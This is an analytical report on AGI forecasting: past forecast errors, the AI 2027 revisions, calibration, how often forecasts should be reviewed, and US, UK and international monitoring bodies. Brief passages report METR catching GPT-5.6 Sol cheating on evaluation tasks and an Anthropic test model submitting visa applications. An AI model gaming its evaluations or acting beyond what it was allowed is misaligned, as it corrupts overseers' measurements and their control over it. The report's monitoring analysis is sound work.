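| An 80% time horizon of three hours | Most forecasters | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 97% on FrontierMath | Todd | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
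| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

All five forecasts were too slow, by between about five months and 28 years. That range is too wide for a government to correct a new AGI forecast by subtracting a typical error. The smallest errors in the table were for quantities with a trend to extend, such as revenue, and the largest was for a breakthrough with no such trend. AGI might resemble either, depending on whether steady improvement is enough to reach it or some ability is still missing.

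Even the direction of the errors is less certain than the table suggests. Todd chose the examples and was one of the forecasters, so this isn't a random sample. The misses also share a cause, which makes them closer to one mistake than to five. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the acceleration of 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. Todd's forecasts became more accurate once that mistake was corrected in late 2025, so anyone who now moves a date earlier because "forecasters are always too slow" may be correcting the same mistake twice.

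Todd also expected benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points when they were doubling, which is an easy mistake to make with any benchmark. A rise from 2% to 4% suggests 6% next if the score is gaining two points at a time, but 8% and then 16% if it is doubling. Superforecasters may have made a similar mistake on a larger scale by assuming that the world will stay roughly as it is. That assumption works well for most questions about wars and elections, but badly for something that doubles every few months.

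Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

Some famous predictions instead overestimated the pace of progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims about AI. By September 2026, only one of the five it had settled had come true, a prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human. Extreme predictions tend to attract more attention, so this list is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Grading predictions only as right or wrong also hides how close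 the misses were. In May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, which makes the 90% prediction look early rather than absurd, at least for AI companies.

### The revisions to AI 2027

Few forecasters have revised their dates as publicly as a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can easily differ from the median. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and the rest later, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

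Late in 2025, Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. The clearest comparison is for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

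| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April revision came from new data and part from a lower requirement. METR's revised time horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by roughly six months at the new rate.

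The medians moved by more than two years, but the uncertainty around them was larger. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Both forecasters' August ranges include all of their own medians in the table, so a government that had planned for the whole range would have had little reason to change its plans.

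The group has also graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something ten months away in the scenario would take about 15. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. With more data, the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. AI 2027 therefore overestimated the pace of progress when most other forecasts underestimated it, though Todd still counts it among the most accurate.

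The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, which estimates that progress had sped up twofold, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a chance below 4% of such a large speed-up by November.

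The group accepts that such an unlikely result suggests something was wrong with the model, but it couldn't establish what. The result itself may also be wrong. The same conversion applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total speed-up puts AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and at the low end there would be much less to explain. The group's other methods mostly gave dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028, but several of them also rely on Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is only modest support.

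Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. The findings are about AI automating AI research, and they don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce AI that matches top experts in every other field. That might require data nobody has collected yet. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% estimate, but a weaker one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, because METR's evidence addresses that forecast.

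*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who changed their forecasts after the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also lists many sceptics who were unmoved. When several forecasters react to one report, their agreement mostly shows that they all found it convincing.

### Why nobody can score AGI forecasts yet

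A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many events, so it can't be done using only the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%, and we start out trusting them equally. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster's probability was five times as high, so we should be about 83% confident that the first is the better forecaster. If it doesn't, we should be about 64% confident in the second. Neither result is close to conclusive. If they had instead given those probabilities for each of ten unrelated events, and five had happened, the odds in favour of the first would be about 165 to 1.

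Forecasters' accuracy on questions that get answered soon, such as what a model will score on a benchmark next year, may be a poor guide to their accuracy about AGI. These questions have exact rules and short deadlines, and a forecaster can often do well by extending a trend line. The date of AGI depends on which required ability AI develops last and how hard that ability is to achieve, and a benchmark forecast may require no opinion on either.

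Skill at forecasting other subjects does not appear to carry over well to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, yet they were among the least accurate groups in Todd's comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months debating the dangers of AI and still disagreed substantially. AI researchers know the technology better, but that doesn't make them good at assigning probabilities, and Sarma and colleagues find no evidence for deciding how much weight to give each group.

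AI systems may soon produce most forecasts, but they don't remove the difficulty of forecasting AGI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election, and the date of AGI is very unlike a traditional question.

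### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry later based its planning on this trend, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

A prediction that AGI is near could speed its arrival by attracting money and talented researchers. Predictions that it is distant may reduce investment or make governments complacent. AI companies and forecasters also know each other and share many assumptions, so an error can spread through both groups without outsiders correcting it.

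An alarming forecast can help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues used their November update to call for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, and their 2027 date assumes no deliberate slowdown. If companies take the advice and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was right. Their August model was easier to check because it also gave probabilities for how much AI would be speeding up research by November. Three months later, they could see that the model needed fixing.

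## How often forecasts should be revisited

Lifland and colleagues found within three months that their August forecasting model was wrong. A government that had adopted the model and reviewed its forecasts once a year would still be using it. At AI's current pace, a sensible default is to revise forecasts every three months, collect easily gathered data more often, and reassess everything once a year. A different schedule would make sense if AI progressed at a different pace or if a government could respond faster.

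### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

An indicator that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> over a review interval of *T* days. For the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete half the time), METR gives a doubling time of 196 days measured from 2019 and 89 days measured from 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file as of October 2026 and reports a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

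| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Every 129 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Six months | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 4.1 times |
| One year | 3.6 times | 7.1 times | 17 times |

People consult a report throughout the year, so with yearly reviews the figure they read is six months old on average. At the middle rate, the true figure by then is 2.7 times the published one.

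Writing a report adds to the delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the month up to 16 March 2026 and came out on 19 May. At the middle rate, the horizon would have grown by about 40% between those dates.

Forecasts can go out of date just as fast. Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and in March it corrected this to about 12. Even from 12 hours, one more doubling would reach the median forecast, around June at the middle rate.

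This calculation shows how out of date the indicator is, not how much closer AGI has come. Suppose AGI requires a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and the best model's is 16 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings. At the middle rate, the horizon grows sevenfold in a year, but that is 2.8 doublings, or 40% of those needed. If AGI also requires something the indicator doesn't capture, such as long-term memory, the horizon could grow sevenfold without AGI getting any closer.

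### Leaving time to respond

A review is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. In the worst case, a warning sign appears the day after a review and nobody notices it until the next one. To be safe, a government therefore needs

review interval + time to measure + time to respond < warning time

where the warning time runs from the first appearance of the sign to the event it warns about.

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before AI agents can complete two-month software projects, which take a person about 320 working hours. Its warning sign is a horizon of 40 hours, which leaves three doublings to prepare. Measuring the horizon takes two weeks, and passing and enforcing the new rules takes nine months.

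| Horizon doubles every | Warning time | Longest safe review interval |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 588 days | 304 days |
| 129 days | 387 days | 103 days |
| 89 days | 267 days | None |

At the middle rate, quarterly reviews are just frequent enough. Yearly reviews would find the sign too late about 72% of the time, assuming it is equally likely to appear on any day of the year.

At the fastest rate, even daily reviews would be too late, because the response alone takes longer than the warning lasts. The government would have to respond faster or choose an earlier sign. Moving the sign from 40 hours to 20 would add 89 days of warning and allow a review every 72 days, but it would cause more false alarms.

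Some responses take too long to prepare after a warning, however often forecasts are revisited. If new unemployment insurance takes three years to set up, about a year's warning is not enough, which is why Sarma and colleagues want governments to build it in advance.

The example also assumes that someone can measure the warning sign. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a government that chose 40 hours as its warning sign today would first have to pay for longer tasks.

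### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

Forecasters who revise often should not be able to predict their own revisions. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but expects to say 40% next month, they should say 40% now. A sound forecaster's probability for a fixed event can go up or down, but the expected change is zero.

AGI forecasts have mostly moved earlier for several years, which does not necessarily violate this rule. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that only the average change has to be zero. A sound forecaster can expect many small changes in one direction if there is also a small chance of a large change in the other.

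Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each of the next three years, for a total of 30%. If the first year passes without it, the forecast falls to 22.2% (20 ÷ 90). If it happens that year, the forecast rises to 100%. The average updated forecast is still 30% (0.9 × 22.2% + 0.1 × 100%), but the forecast has a 90% chance of going down.

That explains forecasts that drift later as nothing happens. But timelines have drifted earlier, perhaps because forecasters allowed for a stall that hasn't happened. A forecaster might think AGI will arrive in four years unless progress stalls, and give a stall a 20% chance each year. The probability of AGI by that date starts at 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup>). After each year without a stall, it rises to 51%, then 64%, 80% and finally 100%. If progress stalls, it falls to zero. This forecaster has a 41% chance of revising upwards four times in a row without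 making any mistake.

Repeatedly shortening a timeline is therefore weak evidence that forecasters are biased. They may have taken seriously the possibility of a slowdown that didn't happen, or they may have reacted too little to each piece of news. One way to tell is to ask how they expect their forecasts to change. Someone who expects to keep moving their date earlier should either be able to name an unlikely development that would move it much later or move the date earlier now.

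Some forecasts have also moved later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo pushed back his date for AGI, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AGI "a decade away". Sarma and colleagues regard such revisions as a healthy sign that people are responding to evidence.

### How much a forecast should move

A forecast can also jump around too much without drifting in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test for this. It compares two quantities:

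- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. A change from 30% to 40% adds 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. It is 0.25 at 50%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If *p* is today's probability and *q* is tomorrow's, then

E[(*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[*q*<sup>2</sup>] − *p*<sup>2</sup> = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

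where E means the average over everything that might happen. The only assumption is that the average of *q* is *p*, which is the rule against predictable revisions.

The test implies that a forecast's current uncertainty determines how much total movement to expect before the question is resolved. A forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 30% chance has an uncertainty of 0.21. The uncertainty will be zero once everyone knows whether AGI arrived, so the forecaster should expect a total movement of 0.21 between now and then.

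| Size of each change | Changes that use up the budget |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 84 |
| 10 points | 21 |
| 30 points | 2.3 |

Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and switches between 30% and 60% every month as the news changes. After a year they are back at 30%, just as uncertain as when they started, but their movement totals 1.08 (12 × 0.3<sup>2</sup>), about five times the budget for the whole life of the forecast.

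One such record doesn't prove that the forecaster is overreacting, because a sound forecaster could have a year of very misleading news. In principle, a sound forecaster could exceed the budget by this much up to 19% of the time. The test is much stronger when applied to many people or many questions.

The budget doesn't determine how many changes to expect, either. The blog post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues for many small changes, but a reply gives an extreme counterexample. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster, spread evenly over the next ten years, would typically change their forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points a week, and would make a large change only if the disaster happened. Evidence about AGI arrives more gradually, with new test results every month, so small changes should be fairly common.

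Outside AI, people often fail the test. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied it to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn. Average movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, when it should have been 100%. Errors in the survey answers could explain some of the excess, but Brown and Chan's simulations suggest not all of it.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A panel that meets every month will mostly see weak evidence, such as a model that scores two points more than the last one, so it is likely to change its forecast too much. When strong evidence arrives, the panel may change its forecast too little. Panel members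 can reduce both errors a little by writing down beforehand how much each possible result would change their forecast.

Nobody can apply the test to most published timelines, because forecasters tend to give only a median date. At every review, they should also publish the probability of the same event by the same date, such as AGI, under one fixed definition, by the end of 2030.

### What accurate forecasters do

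The best evidence on how often to revise comes from a four-year forecasting tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that accurate forecasters tended to make small, frequent changes to their forecasts.

According to its abstract, *Small steps to accuracy* used over 400,000 probability forecasts from the tournament and distinguished three habits: how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed their earlier number. People who moved in small steps were already more accurate early on, while those who tended to change their number instead of confirming it improved more over time.

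Accurate forecasters may revise more often simply because they read more news, so the link between revision and accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other. A randomised part of the research provides stronger evidence about cause. The researchers explain in Scientific American that they gave about half of the participants an hour of training in prediction. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate than the untrained group. But the training may also have improved accuracy in other ways, so the effect of updating alone is still uncertain.

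AI forecasters have less feedback, because AGI has not arrived and they cannot yet check their forecasts of it. They can get some by forecasting benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers' probabilities had become more accurate, while superforecasters' were still too low. Regular reviews therefore seem to help some forecasters, provided each review starts by scoring the previous forecasts.

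### How often people review AI forecasts now

Existing schedules range from about a month to five years. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts for a report every five years. The first two came out in 2016 and 2021. ChatGPT was released 14 months after the second, so anyone relying on AI100 would have had to wait almost four years for the next panel's view of it. Five years is a reasonable interval for studying how AI changes society over a century, but it is far too long for judging whether AGI is near.

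The International AI Safety Report has a more useful schedule, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 and two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The full editions can cover the whole field carefully, while the updates can correct the parts that have changed most.

| Schedule | Usual gap | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Five years | Slow social change |
| Surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues | One to six years | Changes in opinion across the field |
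| International AI Safety Report | About a year, with shorter updates | Agreed summaries of the evidence |
| Lifland and colleagues' timelines | Three to four months | Revised probabilities |
| METR's time horizons | About a month, until May 2026 | Capabilities of new models |

METR's log shows a strength and a weakness of updating whenever companies release models. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added new models on 15 dates, and the longest gap was just over ten weeks. When Metavert checked on 6 October, the latest update was from 8 May. Models were still improving, but METR was running out of tasks that could measure them.

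Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on some tasks, and Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A government can require a review every month, but officials will learn little from it if the test no longer works.

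Release dates are also a poor guide to what companies have internally. In its May risk report, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already planned periodic assessments of whole companies instead of individual models. These assessments can include unreleased models.

### The costs of reviewing too often

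The RAND study argues that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, monitoring should resemble quantitative finance more than traditional technology forecasting. Monitors would follow many indicators in real time, revise quickly, and look for sudden breaks as well as trends. This is a good way to collect data, but a risky way to change forecasts and an even riskier way to change policy.

One reason not to revisit forecasts too often is noise in the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the estimates for two models each have a 95% interval that wide and their errors are independent, the second has to be about 2.7 times the first before the difference is clear. At the middle growth rate, an increase that large takes six months.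 The real wait is probably shorter, because METR gives both models the same tasks and some of the errors cancel. Still, a monthly change of 20% could easily be noise.

A change in measured horizons could also be a correction. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and some fell by up to 20%. The correction erased about six weeks of growth at the middle rate, although the models were no less capable than before.

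A dramatic release can mislead people in the other direction. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a time horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later estimated about 17 hours for an early version, with an upper limit of 55. METR's figure is unreliable at that length, but an official who had revised a forecast because of the 87-hour estimate would probably have had to reverse much of the change.

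Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that progress has accelerated, and that these errors are independent:

| Reviews per year | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 52 | 93% |

Officials who receive a false alarm most years will start to ignore the reports. Monitors can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second, independent measurement before they announce a change in the trend, although waiting leaves officials less time to respond.

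The acceleration of 2024 took about a year to confirm. METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, but the blog post *METR Time Horizons* calls this speculative because it rested on only six data points. Results from METR's larger set of tasks supported the change in January 2026, and Epoch AI's analysis in April also found an acceleration. A quarterly reviewer could have raised the probability of faster progress in early 2025 and kept raising it as evidence arrived, instead of leaving the forecast unchanged until there was proof.

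Changing policy is more disruptive than changing a forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn against starting and stopping research programmes as timelines shift, because projects take years to mature and people take years to train. A government that cancelled a safety programme when Kokotajlo moved his date to 2030 would have wanted to restart it a few months later.

For that reason, Sarma and colleagues think it matters little in practice whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That seems right for a research programme worth funding either way. But the difference does matter for anything that takes two years to build, because it would be ready by 2030 but not by 2027.

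### A schedule in layers

The cost of a review should also affect how often it happens. Suppose the harm from using an old forecast grows in proportion to its age. If a review costs *C*, reviews happen every *T* years, and *L* is the annual loss for each year of age, the total annual cost is

*C* ÷ *T* + *LT* ÷ 2

This is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*C* ÷ *L*. A review that costs 100 times as much should therefore happen a tenth as often. If a $10,000 automated update is worth running every month, a $1 million expert review is worth holding every ten months. The real numbers will differ, but the same interval won't suit every kind of review.

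| What to review | How often | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, chip counts and benchmark scores | As they arrive, with a monthly summary | The data are cheap, and nobody has to change a forecast each time |
| Dangerous capabilities | Before a company uses a new frontier model widely, even internally | The risk can begin before release |
| Probabilities of AGI by fixed dates, and the share of AI research that is automated | Every three months | The horizon grows about 1.6 times, and this interval just passes the lead-time test |
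| Definitions, forecasting models and long-term policy | Every year | These need careful work, and frequent reversals are expensive |
| Broad social effects | Every five years | The most important changes may be slow |

Because the measurements are noisy, the quarterly review should compare the latest results with those from six months earlier as well as those from the last quarter. It should usually change the probabilities by a few points. The summaries that California requires from the largest developers would supply some of the information at the right time.

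An unscheduled review makes sense after a result that the last forecast considered very unlikely, but reviewers have to allow for how many results they are watching. If they predict 20 quantities each quarter with 90% intervals, about two will fall outside those intervals even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. One such miss is normal, but five would be a good reason to meet early.

The quarterly interval depends mostly on the doubling time. At each meeting, reviewers could schedule the next one for when they expect the horizon to have grown by about 60%, or 0.7 doublings. At the middle rate, that takes 90 days.

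Reviews can be less frequent if progress slows. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The recent speed came partly from scaling up reinforcement learning, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending on it once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would grow as much between reviews held every five months as it does in two and a half months at the recent pace.

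If progress were much faster, scheduled reviews would be almost useless. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers a doubling time of one month, based on a simple reading of Anthropic's estimates of its speed-up. The horizon would then grow eightfold in a quarter, and the 60% rule would require a review every three weeks. METR's evaluations take at least one or two weeks each, so reviewers would barely finish one before the next was due. They would need automated tests running inside the companies, and somebody authorised to act on the results between meetings.

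How often to review forecasts depends as much on response time as on the pace of progress. In the earlier example, a government that could act in three months instead of nine could safely wait nine months between reviews at the middle rate. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI's effects depend mainly on how fast firms reorganise, a yearly review of productivity is frequent enough. But they also want early warning of AI that improves itself, and a yearly review is a poor way to get it.

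## Whether present monitors are enough

Quarterly forecasts of AGI need fresh measurements, including some from models the public can't use. Many organisations now measure AI progress, but most can access those models only if the companies choose to let them. A Pentagon committee has a legal mandate that explicitly mentions AGI, but as of the end of June 2026 there was no public evidence that it had ever met.

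### Two government testing centres

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best government monitor. It tests frontier models, some before release, and publishes the trends it finds. The Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that the American centre's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, which puts AISI's at about $80 million a year. IFP thinks the American centre would need roughly that much to do all its assigned work. But no British law requires companies to give AISI their models, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

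The American centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, has a similar official role. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Unlike AISI, it also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", according to its page on the NIST website. These jobs can conflict, because a public finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

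The centre still has no permanent director. Collin Burns was dismissed in April, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, whose White House source blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press's November story that staff were asked to report informally to a White House office relies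 on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The centre had little influence over the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, so closer ties to the people who make such decisions would fix a weakness. But its findings would then be easier to suppress, so it would be more important for outsiders to see them.

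Outsiders have been seeing less of the US government's work on testing AI models. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why. In June, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter calling for CAISI to resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked why CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats,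 *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

The centre is still publishing, though some coverage suggests otherwise. NIST lists several newer items, including pages on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a joint exercise with AISI, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Z.ai lets anyone download these models, so other researchers could have tested them anyway. A government centre adds much more by reporting on models that only it and the developer can examine, and this centre seems to have stopped publishing those reports.

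### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, the day of the order renaming AI, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

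1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

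The first layer is ambitious because it starts during training, well before most outside testers see a model. But the reports go only to the company's board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company could follow every step and still tell the government and the public nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his administration hasn't said how it will check that companies comply.

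The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for later laws.

The administration also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate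 "delayed notification". The warning suggests that officials felt they were hearing about incidents too late.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. This would be an improvement if companies used it, but it would mostly cover things that had gone wrong. A company whose AI had started doing half of its research without any accident might have nothing to report.

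The task force's first study, assigned to the president's science advisers, has a similar gap. It is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The advisers could discuss AGI or automated research under the last heading, but nobody has specifically asked them to estimate how close either is.

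### The Pentagon committee

Congress did ask for something like that estimate in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the secretary of defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

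The committee must analyse where AI models are heading "across multiple time horizons", including technologies that could lead to AGI. It must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and write a policy for systems that approach or reach it. The law requires it to meet at least every three months and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public. No other American monitor is so clearly instructed to look ahead to AGI, and the quarterly meetings suit the current pace of progress.

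Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material, as of 30 June, showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or held a first meeting. It may have done both, because the law doesn't require it to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans. The January report should show how much work the committee has done.

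Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It has no staff or budget, and its members have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report that satisfies Congress but can't settle difficult disagreements. They also point to earlier Pentagon committees that made progress on software modernisation and autonomous systems. Interest from even one or two members of Congress could be enough for this one to do the same.

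The Pentagon's record on staffing AI oversight isn't encouraging. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That office has a different job, but a committee without staff will have to borrow people.

The committee will also disband on 31 December 2027. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during that year, so the committee could close just as its subject becomes urgent. If their forecast is a few years too early, the American government may have nobody with a legal duty to follow progress toward AGI when it arrives. Congress could fix this cheaply by extending the committee and asking for a new report every year.

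### International panels and private trackers

The International AI Safety Report is the best public summary of the evidence. Its writers decide the content, and governments around the world nominate advisers, which makes the report hard for any one country or company to dismiss. But the writers work mainly from published research, so a result that a company keeps secret won't appear in the report until somebody else discovers it.

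A newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It summarises research in a yearly report, covers only non-military uses of AI, and can't inspect companies. Its main advantage is that it belongs to all UN members, including many countries that have no testing institute and little influence over the companies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a set of indicators that compare AI's capabilities with people's. First published in June 2025, they rate AI from one to five on nine scales, such as language, problem solving and manipulating objects. The scales are easy to understand and could show which human abilities AI still lacks. But the first ratings described AI as it stood in late 2024. At its middle growth rate, the time horizon about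 triples in seven months, so ratings that take that long to appear are already out of date.

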